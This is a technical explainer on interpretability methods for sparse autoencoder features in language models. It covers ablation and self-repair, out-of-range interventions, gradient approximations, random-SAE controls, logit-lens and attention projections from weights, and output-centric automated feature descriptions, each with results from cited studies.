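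In real models, measuring direct effect or total effect sometimes gives similar results. *Successor Heads* (2023) examines attention heads that help a model continue ordered sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday". When the researchers replaced a head's output with its output on other text, continuing such sequences accounted for 33% of what the head did when measured by direct effect and 30% when measured by total effect.

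### Later components that compensate

Neuron Q illustrates a common objection to ablation. If later components make up for whatever a researcher removes, the total effect will understate the feature's importance. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for individual attention heads. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

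For feature A this would be −0.75 − (−3) = 2.25. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) measures compensation by adding up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers. That sum is also 2.25 here, because Q's contribution to "are" goes from −2.25 to 0.

Rushing and Nanda ablated attention heads in models of several families and sizes, using ordinary text. For many heads in later layers, the correct token's logit fell by less than the head's direct effect on it, because the rest of the model compensated. This compensation was usually incomplete, and for the same head it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the direct effect, so the correct token's logit was higher without the head.

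Some of the compensation comes from normalization. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a component usually shortens the stream, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute 30% of self-repair to this, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. They recommend either freezing the normalization factor or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the stream's length the most.

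Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of the rest is opposition that existed before the ablation. Neuron Q always subtracts three quarters of the first number, so it subtracts nothing when that number is zero, without detecting that anything is missing. The researchers tested this idea on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the preference for the right verdict. When the researchers varied the signal in these neurons, the contributions of 68 of 81 later directions changed roughly in proportion, and 52 of those 68 opposed the signal. Lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted the responses at intermediate strengths with a median error of 9% of each direction's range.

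These later directions were selected for their links to words for truth and falsity, and the lines hold only within the neurons' natural range, so the result may not cover all compensation. Where the result does apply, ablation correctly measures what the model would lose without a component, whereas the direct effect measures how much the component itself pushes towards a token.

### Activations outside the normal range

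An intervention can also produce an internal state that no text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that this is common across a wide range of methods. Such a state can be harmless if the unusual part lies in directions that later layers ignore. But the state may activate a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary text, and that pathway may produce the expected answer. The researcher would then credit the feature with a role it doesn't have.

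In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted pathways in four models that are inactive on every test prompt, but that an intervention can activate by pushing a later layer beyond its natural range. They then patched and shifted activations to change a verb's number or a pronoun's gender. They switched the pathways off and repeated an intervention to see whether its effect had depended on them.

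Measuring how far the edited activation lies from natural ones failed as a safeguard on the pronoun task. Two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying the successes that relied on a planted pathway, where guessing would score 0.5. These false successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were.

A check on the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen repeated each intervention while keeping every later neuron within its range on natural prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. The check scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unnatural.

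They also applied the check to models without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one method on verb agreement. That method searches for a direction to swap while avoiding the directions that normally carry the answer. These results suggest that ordinary patching rarely relies on abnormal activations, at least those visible in single neurons. But none of the interventions edited an SAE feature, so they provide little evidence about steering a feature to several times its natural maximum. A simple precaution is to repeat the experiment at activations that the feature reaches on real text.

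### Averages that hide opposite effects

Researchers usually report an intervention's average effect over a dataset. If steering a feature raises a token's logit by 3 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average effect is +1, but the claim that the feature promotes the token is wrong on half of the prompts.

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note, describes two real cases. In the first, an SAE feature appeared important for the task with Mary and John when its effect was averaged over all prompts, but it was involved only when the names came in one of the two orders. In the second, steering a model on questions about gun rights changed the average answer smoothly, but a significant fraction of individual answers moved the opposite way.

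The note recommends reporting the variance along with the mean. Plotting the effect for each prompt is more informative still, because it makes a mixture of two groups visible. Trying enough ways of dividing the prompts into subgroups will produce a pattern by chance, so a researcher who suspects a difference between subgroups should test it on new prompts.

### Gradients as a substitute

Running a separate intervention for each of a million features is expensive, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient g, which describes how the output responds to a very small change in each coordinate of the activation. The estimated effect of an ablation is the dot product of the edit with the gradient:

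estimated effect = −z_i (d_i · g)

The gradient times the activation z_i gives the exact effect of ablating a feature if the output depends linearly on z_i. Otherwise the slope may change between the feature's current value and zero. Suppose the output depends on z_i only through a later neuron that computes max(0, z_i − 3). At z_i = 5 the slope is 1, so the gradient predicts that ablation will lower the output by 5. The true change is 2, because the neuron already outputs 0 once z_i falls to 3.

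Guo and colleagues compared gradient estimates of a feature's effect with real ablations of single features in four combinations of model and SAE. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91 to 97% of cases. Predictions from a regression of the output on the feature's activation, which is correlational evidence, were right in only 17 to 35%.

One example, chosen afterwards as an illustration, is the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that a correlational method ranked first barely changed this probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the vector removed was only a quarter as long as the first. The gradient predicted both results closely, so it is a good way to choose which features to test. However, getting the sign right is a lenient standard,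 and a claim about the size of an effect still requires the full intervention.

### SAEs with random parts

A feature can have a real effect even if the SAE has not discovered a unit that the model uses. Its decoder row is a direction in the residual stream, and a push in almost any direction may change something. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) counts the features whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold. A trained SAE had 328 of them, and 225 remained when the researchers replaced its decoder with random directions. With a random encoder, the count rose to 3,040 because nearly all of the SAE's features (16,367) were then active. A large number of causally effective features is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has learned anything.

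Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made a similar comparison on a standard editing test. The test encodes a word such as "Paris" and learns which feature activations to replace with those from "Tokyo", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the first fact and success at preserving others. An edit that did nothing should therefore score about 0.5. These are the results for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

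| SAE | What training could not change freely | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Decoder rows, which had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | Encoder columns, fixed at random values | 0.64 |
| Frozen decoder | Decoder rows, fixed at random values | 0.56 |

The soft-frozen SAE did as well at causal editing as the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its rows have almost no chance of aligning with any particular meaningful direction. They conclude that success at causal editing doesn't prove that an SAE's features are meaningful.

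That conclusion seems right for this test, but it would be an overstatement to say that random features work just as well. A row with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in a learned direction, and the encoder could adapt. The SAE with a fully random decoder did much worse, with a score of 0.56, which is not far above the score for doing nothing. Across all the layers, models and variants tested, the trained SAE was significantly better in 20 of 30 comparisons.

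The test also lets each edit use many features at once, and a large set of random directions can be combined to produce almost any change. Makelov and colleagues ran a similar control on the task with Mary and John, but they limited how many features each edit could remove or add. With that limit, an SAE with a frozen random decoder did significantly worse than a trained one. Limiting the number of features probably makes a test better at distinguishing trained decoders from random ones, although the two experiments also used different models and tasks. To check a claim about a single feature, researchers can run the same intervention on features from an SAE with a random decoder.

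### Matched controls

Suppose ablating a feature lowers a logit by 0.4. To interpret this result, a researcher needs to know what ablating another feature would do under the same conditions.

A comparison between features should first match the size of the edits, because removing a longer vector usually does more damage. Liu and Deng required the decoder rows in each of their pairs to have lengths within 5% of each other. The edits can still differ in size if one feature is more active, because the vector removed is the decoder row times the activation. Besides the logit of one token, they measured the change in the whole next-token distribution using KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. The median divergence was between 0.02 and 0.38 for the chosen features and at most 0.005 for their partners, so removing the partners did not have large effects on other candidates for the next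 token.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares each feature tied to a single token with five random features of similar activation strength at the same positions. Across two families of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, ablating the single-token features caused more damage than ablating the random ones. This was true even among the quarter of single-token features with the weakest activations, so strong activation doesn't explain the difference.

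When an intervention targets a set of features, a control with the same number of random features may produce a longer or shorter combined vector, because the features' decoder rows may reinforce or cancel each other. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a control that adds random features one at a time until their combined vector is about as long as the original set's.

Controls should also be active about as often as the feature being tested. If two features each lower a logit by 1 wherever they are active, but one is active on 10% of tokens and the other on 0.1%, their average effects over the whole text differ by a factor of 100. Measuring only where each feature is active removes this difference, but a feature active on most text may still serve some general function, so that ablating it disrupts everything.

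According to *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of image models, features from two SAEs add the same vectors only if they point the same way and are active on the same tokens with equal strength. Decoder row similarity measures only whether they point the same way, so researchers who compare features also have to match where and how strongly they are active. As a control, the study shuffles the matches so that each feature is paired with another feature's counterpart.

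Patching also needs a control prompt. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses sentences with a subject and a distracting second noun, each of which can be singular or plural. Changing the subject gives a donor prompt that requires a different verb. Changing the distractor gives a control prompt that differs from the original by just as many words but requires the same verb. If patching a feature from the control prompt also changes the verb, the feature can't be responding to the subject's number alone. The paper also repeats the edits with random sets of active features. It chooses features on one set of templates and words and tests them on another. Testing on the same set would overstate the chosen features' effects, because the features that look best among thousands of candidates do so partly by chance.

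## Reading a feature's effects from the model's weights

Researchers can calculate part of a feature's effect from the model's weights, without running the model. An intervention, by contrast, requires a prompt, and its result holds for that prompt. A feature always writes in the same direction, given by its decoder row, and the later matrices that process this direction are also the same for every text. Multiplying the decoder row by one of these matrices gives the feature's effect through that matrix.

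### From a decoder row to output tokens

When feature i has an activation of z_i, it adds z_i d_i to the residual stream, where d_i is its decoder row. Let r be the rest of the stream at the final position and W_U the unembedding. If we ignore normalization and assume that the later layers add the same outputs with or without the feature, the logits are

(r + z_i d_i)W_U = rW_U + z_i(d_i W_U)

The feature's direct effect on the logits is therefore z_i times the vector d_i W_U, which has one number for each token in the vocabulary. The vector d_i W_U is called the *decoder–unembedding projection*. Interpreting a vector from inside the model by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix is known as the *logit lens*.

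As an example, take a stream of three numbers, a vocabulary of three tokens and this unembedding:

| | "is" | "are" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Second number | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third number | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose feature D has the decoder row (1, 0.5, 0). Its projection is

"is": 1 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5

"are": 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5

"the": 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

D promotes "are" most and "is" least. The 0.5 from the second number doesn't affect the probabilities, because it raises every logit equally and the softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. The gap between "are" and "is" grows by 3 for each unit of activation. D therefore multiplies the ratio of the probability of "are" to that of "is" by e³, or about 20, at an activation of 1, and by e⁶, or about 403, at an activation of 2. A list of a feature's top tokens can thus describe the effects of strong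 activations well but be a poor guide to weak ones, which barely change the probabilities.

Suppose feature E has the decoder row (0, 0, 1). Its projection is zero for all three tokens, so this method shows no effect. The feature can still change the model's answer by changing what an attention head copies or the length of the residual stream vector.

### Sets of tokens that features promote

GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each feature's projection is a list of 50,257 numbers. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (Bloom and Lin, 2024), an informal post, examines these lists for SAE features at layer 8 of the model. The numbers in most lists look like a bell curve with some outliers, and the tokens at the outliers often share a theme. For example, one feature's most promoted tokens were about statistics. Its most suppressed tokens had no visible theme, which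 is common.

The shape of the list gives a rough idea of what a feature does. When a list has a few extreme outliers, the feature usually promotes specific tokens, such as closing brackets or quotation marks. When the list has a longer tail on the positive side, the feature often promotes a broader set, such as digits, words in capitals or verbs in one form. Some lists have two humps, which separate tokens by whether they start with a space or a capital letter. Other features seem mainly to suppress a set of tokens.

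To test whether a feature promotes a set of tokens, Bloom and Lin borrowed a method from genetics. They ranked the whole vocabulary by the feature's projection and went down the ranking, adding to a running total for each token in the set and subtracting for each token outside it. The total climbs high if the set is concentrated near the top. In their tests of verb forms, the highest score went to feature 5382, for verbs ending in "-ing". The software that sorted tokens into parts of speech had wrongly included "Viking", "Ring" and "String" in this set, but the feature did not promote them, so in this case it matched the grammatical category more closely than the set did.

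Other features are harder to label. Feature 18006 promotes both past-tense verbs and past participles, but the two sets overlap so much that the test can't show which one matters. Feature 2896 scored highly for boys' names, but "male" describes it better. It also promotes titles such as "Mr", its ten most suppressed tokens are mostly related to women, and it often seems to fire on punctuation after "he" or "his". The test can only find sets that someone thought to include. Bloom and Lin used it on just the 5,000 features with the most skewed lists and didn't estimate how many high scores would occur by chance.

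Features can also promote or suppress tokens based on their spelling. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) listed the 100 tokens that each feature in the last layer of Gemma-2-2B promotes most and the 100 it suppresses most. For 114 features, at least 90 of the tokens in one of the two lists started with the same letter. These features affect the first letter of the next token, whereas the "starts with S" feature that Chanin and colleagues studied responds to the first letter of the current word. A label such as "the letter S" would not distinguish between the two kinds of feature.

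### Four projections and three measures of coherence

Liu and Deng avoid choosing sets of tokens in advance by measuring how much a feature's top tokens resemble one another. They apply this to every feature in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They also calculate three other projections for each feature:

| Projection | Calculation | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | Encoder column with the token embeddings | Which tokens activate the feature |
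| Output tokens | Decoder row with the unembedding | Which next tokens the feature promotes |
| Attention queries | Decoder row with a head's query matrix | Where the head attends from the feature's position |
| Attention keys | Decoder row with a head's key matrix | How much the head attends to the feature's position |

The token embeddings are the vectors that the model looks up for each token at the start. Only the input projection concerns what activates the feature. Ablation can't test it, because setting a feature to zero removes the feature's output but doesn't show what activates it.

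For the two token projections, Liu and Deng use three measures of coherence:

- *Levenshtein similarity* compares spelling. It counts the single-letter edits that turn one token into another, divides by the length of the longer token and subtracts the result from 1. The tokens "pull" and "pulled" score 1 − 2/6 = 0.67, while "red" and "blue" score 0.
- *Cosine similarity* compares the tokens' embeddings, which tend to point in similar directions if the tokens have related uses.
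- *Top-100 entropy* measures how evenly the feature's effect is spread over its 100 highest-scoring tokens. Low entropy means that a few tokens dominate.

A feature counts as *semantic* if it does better than a cutoff on all three scores. Each cutoff is the median score in one layer, which for output tokens is about two thirds of the way through the model. Liu and Deng use the same cutoffs in every other layer. Requiring similar spelling as well as similar embeddings favours features that promote variants of one word, so a feature that promotes synonyms could fail.

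As a check, Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged whether a feature's top five tokens had one coherent meaning, without seeing how the measures had classified the feature. Its answers matched the classification in 90 to 94% of cases on average, depending on the model studied and the projection. But the test included only features that had passed all three measures or failed all three, so it left out the hard cases, where the measures disagreed.

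### Coherent tokens at different depths

In both Gemma models, the share of semantic features is high in the early layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. Averaged over all layers, 24.0% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B have coherent output tokens. The input projection also gives a U shape, with averages of 24.7% and 25.2%.

In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, features with coherent input tokens appear in the early layers and those with coherent output tokens in the later ones, with almost none of either kind at layer 11. On average, 8.9% of features have coherent input tokens and 20.8% have coherent output tokens.

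Liu and Deng trace the difference to the models' embeddings. Gemma-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final stream into logits (*tied embeddings*), while Llama-3.1-8B uses two separate matrices. With tied embeddings, a high score in the output projection can mean that the feature promotes a token, or only that its decoder row resembles the token's input vector. In Gemma-2, an early feature that only records that the current word is "keys" would rank "keys" high among its output tokens, even though "keys" rarely follows "keys". The left side of Gemma's U is therefore weak evidence that early features affect the next token. GPT-2 also has tied embeddings, and Bloom and Lin raise the same problem for their feature for girls' names, which fires on such names and also promotes them.

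The two projections differ in Gemma-2 because a feature's encoder column and decoder row point in different directions. The average cosine similarity between the column and row is about 0.8 in Gemma-2-9B, but about 0.55 in early layers. It is much lower throughout Llama-3.1-8B.

The percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs. When Liu and Deng moved all three cutoffs from the 25th to the 75th percentile of strictness, the average share of features with coherent output tokens in Gemma-2-9B fell from 50.5% to 10.0%. A figure such as 25.6% therefore means little outside this classification. The pattern across layers is much more stable. For output tokens, it had a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the original at every setting.

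The entropy measure is less convincing for input tokens. The highest possible entropy over 100 tokens is the natural logarithm of 100, or 4.6052, and the cutoff for Gemma-2-9B is 4.6050. The typical feature's effect is therefore almost uniform over its top 100 tokens, and the measure separates features by tiny differences in entropy.

### Ablating features with coherent output tokens

The projection predicts that removing a feature will lower the logit of its top token. Liu and Deng tested the effect of removal with the matched pairs described earlier. At eight layers in each of the two larger models, they drew 100 semantic features and found partners for between 51 and 99 of them. Each partner had to fail all three measures of coherence. These are the results for some of the layers:

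| Model and layer | Median logit change, semantic feature | Median logit change, partner | Pairs where the semantic feature had the larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 5 | 1.36 | 0.04 | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 40 | 7.13 | 0.03 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 30 | 4.64 | 0.09 | 88% |

The weights alone were enough to identify a token that the feature would affect on real text, which can't be done from a list of activating examples. The effects are largest near the output, as expected, because fewer layers remain to alter or cancel the feature's contribution.

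However, the logit changes are absolute values. The projection predicts that removing a feature will lower the logit of its top token, but the experiment would have counted a rise of 2 the same as a fall of 2. The removal could also alter what later layers computed, so the changes are total effects, and part of each one may come from paths that the projection ignores. This matters most in the early layers. At layer 5 of Gemma-2-9B, the median change of 1.36 shows that these features affect their top tokens, but not that they do so by writing directly to the output.

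The choice of prompts probably makes the effects look larger than usual. Liu and Deng tested each semantic feature on the text where it is most active, cut off at the token where it peaks. The partner feature only had to be active there, perhaps weakly, so some of the gap between their effects may come from a difference in activation. The experiment is good evidence that the features affect these tokens at the highest strengths they reach on real text. A separate test would be needed to measure how much they contribute on typical text, where their activations are lower.

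### How a feature directs attention

An attention head computes how much to copy from each position. It multiplies the stream at the current position by a query matrix W_Q to get a *query*, and the stream at each position it can copy from by a key matrix W_K to get a *key*. The attention score for a pair of positions is the dot product of the query and the key, divided by a constant. A softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and the head copies from each position in proportion to its share.

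Because the stream is a sum of what the features write (plus a bias and the SAE's error), the score also breaks down into a sum. Ignoring normalization, one query feature i and one key feature j contribute

z_i z_j s_ij, where s_ij = (d_i W_Q) · (d_j W_K) / √d_head

Here d_head is the number of entries in a query or key. This formula doesn't include the unembedding, so a feature can strongly affect attention even if its output tokens are incoherent or its output projection is zero.

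Feature E, which writes only to the third number of the stream, can change an answer this way. Suppose the model has read "keys" and "cabinet". The stream is (2, 0, 0) at "keys" and (0, 0, 1) at "cabinet", where E is active. An attention head uses twice the third number as its query and the first number as its key, and it copies the first number from the positions it attends to. At "cabinet" the query is 2, so the score is 2 × 2 = 4 for "keys" and 2 × 0 = 0 for "cabinet" itself. The head therefore gives 98% of its attention to "keys" and adds 0.98 × 2 = 1.96 to the first number at "cabinet". The unembedding above then gives "are" a score of 3.93.

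If we ablate E, the query is 0 and both attention scores are 0. The head then divides its attention equally and adds only 1 to the first number, so the score of "are" falls to 2. E makes the head copy the plural information from "keys" but writes none itself.

In real attention heads, queries and keys have many dimensions. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) find in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that high attention scores arise when features in the query and the key align within small shared subspaces.

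*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) applies the same breakdown to individual prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using each feature's actual activation. One prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and ends with "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model completes it with "Sally". The heads that copy "Sally" attend to that name partly because a feature for names of aunts and uncles is active there. The researchers removed this feature only from the calculation of attention scores in a chosen set of heads, so the name was still available to copy. The model then predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". This is unusually direct evidence that a feature acts through attention, because the edit left the feature's other paths unchanged.

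A feature on the query side of attention can matter just as much. When asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), the model answers "grand". When Kamath and colleagues inhibited "opposite" features on the query side, it began to predict near-synonyms of "petit" such as "peu" and "faible". In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, "correct answer" features were active on the option "1945" and drew attention to it. Lowering these features on "1945" and raising them on a wrong option changed the model's answer. A fixed list of output tokens could not describe this effect, because a "correct answer" feature can support A, B or C depending on where it is active.

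### Finding attention features from weights alone

Liu and Deng looked for such features without using any prompts. They calculated s_ij for every pair of features in a layer, in every head of the next layer. For each query feature, they then applied a softmax over all key features, as if the head's attention were divided among every feature in the SAE.

A feature is a *query specialist* if, in at least one head, the ten keys it attends to most receive more than 95% of its attention. It is a *key hub* if, in at least one head, the ten queries that attend to it most give it more than 25% of their attention on average. Averaged over layers, 53.8% of features in Gemma-2-9B are query specialists, compared with 39.5% in Gemma-2-2B and 9.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. Most of these specialists qualify in only a few heads. Key hubs are rarer, at 6.2%, 2.9% and 0.9% respectively.

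The ablations resembled those for output tokens, except that the partners were features that failed both criteria in every head. For query specialists, Liu and Deng measured how much the predicted head's attention changed at the position where the feature fired. For key hubs, they measured how much attention from later positions to the feature's position changed.

| | Median ratio of the feature's effect to its partner's, by layer | Pairs where the feature had the larger effect |
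|---|---|---|
| Query specialists | 43 to 2,161 | 93–100% |
| Key hubs | 9 to 37 | 88–98% |

The ratios are large partly because the partners had almost no effect. For key hubs, the median change was between 0.0001 and 0.003, or at most 0.3 percentage points of attention. The change is averaged over many later positions, and the hub may have been irrelevant to most of them, so the average could hide a large change at a few positions. The experiment also used each feature's strongest prompt and tested the head where its score was highest. It supports the claim that the weights can be used to predict which head a feature will influence. Unlike Kamath and colleagues' work, it doesn't measure whether the change in attention alters the output.

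In both Gemma models and in the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, features without coherent output tokens have higher attention scores on average than semantic features, although the two groups overlap a lot. In Llama's early layers, features with coherent input tokens can score higher. Liu and Deng suggest that recognizing incoming tokens and passing them on requires a lot of attention. So an incoherent list of output tokens is a reason to check a feature's effects on attention before dismissing it as noise.

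The weights also reflect how each model's attention layers are arranged. Gemma-2 alternates between layers that attend only to nearby text and layers that attend to all of it. The number of specialists rises and falls in the same two-layer pattern in both Gemma models, but not in Llama-3.1-8B, which doesn't alternate layer types. In all three models, attention scores are largest in the middle layers.

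Several simplifications limit what these scores can predict:

- The simulated competition includes thousands of features at once. On real text the positions compete, and each has its own small set of active features. Even with the real activations, a high score for one position doesn't explain the head's attention until one knows the scores of the others.
- Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 both rotate queries and keys according to their positions, so the same two features can interact differently at different distances. The formula for s_ij leaves this out.
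- If an SAE splits one direction between two features, each gets only part of the score and both may miss the cutoff. This may be one reason why Llama-3.1-8B, whose SAE has twice as many features as Gemma-2-9B's, has fewer specialists.
- The calculation covers only the next layer's attention. A feature that matters two layers later, or that acts through an MLP, can look inactive. Researchers can multiply a decoder row by a later feature's encoder column to get a virtual weight between the two, but that product also follows only a linear path.

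### Directions that change the model's confidence

A projection can't exactly include the normalization before the unembedding, because that step depends on the length of the whole residual stream vector. Liu and Deng instead normalize each decoder row separately. For attention scores in Gemma-2-9B, they compared the resulting feature rankings with rankings computed without normalization and found average correlations between 0.88 and 0.99. The choice between the two approximations therefore has little effect on these rankings, but neither uses the length of an actual residual stream vector.

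Some features affect the output mainly through normalization. Suppose the toy stream is (2, 0, 0) and the model divides it by its root mean square, the square root of the average squared entry. The first number becomes 1.73, so "are" scores 3.46, "is" scores −1.73 and "the" scores 0. "Are" has a probability of 96%. If feature E now adds 2 to the third number, the root mean square increases and the first number becomes only 1.22 after division. The logits for "are" and "is" shrink towards zero and the probability of "are" falls to 90%, so E has made the model less confident without favouring any token.

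*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that a small set of directions in GPT-2's 768-dimensional residual stream has almost no effect on the logits. Certain neurons write almost exclusively to these directions, which increases the length of the residual stream vector while barely changing the logits directly.

Sun and colleagues found SAE features that align with such directions in the last layer of Gemma-2-2B. These features make up 0.4% of all features in that layer, but 40% of those active on more than a tenth of tokens. Their activating examples are hard to interpret, and their output projections mostly list tokens that the model rarely saw in training. Someone who relied on either the examples or the projections would probably conclude that these features do nothing useful.

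Ablation gave a different result for one of them, feature 14325. Removing what it writes to the residual stream changed the entropy of the model's predictions (how spread out the probabilities are) far more than removing randomly chosen features did. The effect shrank substantially when Sun and colleagues repeated the ablation with the normalization factor frozen, which means much of it had come from a change in the length of the residual stream vector. Ablating some other features in these directions barely changed entropy, and what they do is still unknown.

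## Describing and selecting features by their effect on the output

A list of the tokens a feature promotes needs interpreting, much as a list of activating examples does. Someone has to describe what the tokens have in common, then check that the description predicts how the feature changes the model's text. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) automated both steps in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* and compared the results with ordinary labels. They studied 9,600 SAE features from Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2 Small, and 2,560 neurons from Llama-3.1-8B Instruct.

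### Three methods for writing a description

In each method, a language model (GPT-4o mini) reads some data about a feature and writes a short description. Only the data differ:

- *MaxAct* uses the text on which the feature is most active. This is the usual way to label a feature.
- *VocabProj* uses the decoder–unembedding projection. The describing model sees the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest.
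- *TokenChange* uses an intervention. The researchers run 32 random snippets of text through the model, first unchanged and then with the feature clamped to a high value. They average the change in each token's logit over all positions and snippets, and pass on the tokens that changed most.

VocabProj therefore covers only the direct effect on the logits, while TokenChange measures a total effect.

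The team's blog post, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, gives an example from layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B. Feature 5635 is most active on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", so MaxAct describes it as references to political events and milestones. Its top output tokens are "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year", which VocabProj describes as concepts of time measurement. It takes both descriptions to suggest that the feature helps the model continue "election" with "year" or "inauguration" with "day".

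Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the methods either by giving the describing model all the raw data at once or by joining the finished descriptions end to end.

The output methods also need much less computation. For Gemma-2-2B's MLP features, the team estimates that MaxAct needs about 140 times as much as VocabProj and almost 400 times as much as TokenChange, even with a small sample of text.

### Testing descriptions against inputs and outputs

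For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads a description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five than on the other five. This standard is lenient because one activating sentence can be enough. But a description fails if the feature stays inactive on all ten sentences, which can easily happen with rare features.

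In the output test, the researchers clamp the feature while the model continues three neutral openings, such as "I think". They repeat this with two other features chosen at random. GPT-4o mini then picks which of the three sets of text best matches the first feature's description. Random guessing would be correct a third of the time.

To keep the interventions comparable, the researchers choose clamping values that change the model's next-token distribution by a fixed amount, a KL divergence of 0.25 or 0.5. Each amount gives one positive and one negative value, so half of the texts come from clamping the feature to a negative value, which SAE features never take without intervention. In one published example, the description is "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions". The texts with a positive value mention an epidemic and a migration crisis, but those with a negative value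 have no visible theme, so half of the evidence may be of little use to the judge.

This table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed each test for three groups of SAE features. The margins of error are between 1 and 3 points.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, MLP: input | Output | GPT-2 Small, residual stream: input | Output | GPT-2 Small, MLP: input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.4 | 49.6 | 44.4 | 44.1 | 39.7 | 34.0 |
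| VocabProj | 20.2 | 48.2 | 23.7 | 42.8 | 6.3 | 38.3 |
| TokenChange | 25.4 | 53.1 | 25.4 | 43.4 | 6.1 | 36.5 |
| All three, raw data | 62.7 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 37.1 |
| All three, joined descriptions | 39.1 | 55.5 | 42.4 | 46.9 | 24.4 | 37.2 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that MaxAct does best on the input test, while the output methods do better on the output test. In these groups, MaxAct leads on the input test by 19 to 33 points, but scores on the output test are much closer. There, MaxAct scores slightly higher than both output methods in GPT-2's residual stream and higher than VocabProj on the Llama features, though these gaps are within the margin of error. The output methods have a clearer advantage in the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, where VocabProj passes the output test 56.5% of the time, TokenChange 54.9% and MaxAct 49.2%.

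For the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, the researchers also tested activation-based labels from a more elaborate pipeline. It writes several candidate labels and keeps the one that best predicts activations. This raised the score on the input test from 85.6% to 89.8%, but the output methods still did better on the output test.

Each method does best on the test that resembles its own data, so some of its advantage there is built into the comparison. TokenChange collects tokens by amplifying a feature, and the output test amplifies the feature again on other prompts. A high score on that test shows that the effect carries over to new prompts, but not that the feature has this effect at its natural strength.

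Even the best descriptions often fail the output test. The highest pass rate in the table is 55.5% for the Llama features, 47.2% for GPT-2's residual stream and 38.3% for its MLP layers, where guessing would give 33%. For residual stream features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, some combined descriptions passed more than 60% of the time. Some of the failures may come from the test itself, which the researchers call fairly noisy. Stronger steering doesn't solve the problem because it degrades the text. With the KL divergence at 1, for example, a feature for purchasing made the model keep repeating "purchase". People may not be better judges. When six graduate students rated descriptions of 100 Gemma features, the methods ranked as they had in the automated tests, but VocabProj did somewhat worse on outputs than expected. The researchers suspect that people struggle to notice subtle changes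 across many texts.

### Benefits of combining inputs and outputs

Adding output tokens to the activating examples helps a describing model predict what activates the feature. In the table, the combined raw data scored 6 to 16 points higher than MaxAct on the input test. This is probably because the two kinds of data often share a theme, which the output tokens help the describing model recognise in the examples.

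Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 features from Gemma-2-2B by hand, using only descriptions that had passed the tests:

- In 41% of cases, the two descriptions were similar.
- In 23%, they covered different aspects of one role. One feature is active on text about business competition and promotes "war", as in "trade war" and "bidding war".
- In another 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description.
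- In the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear relation.

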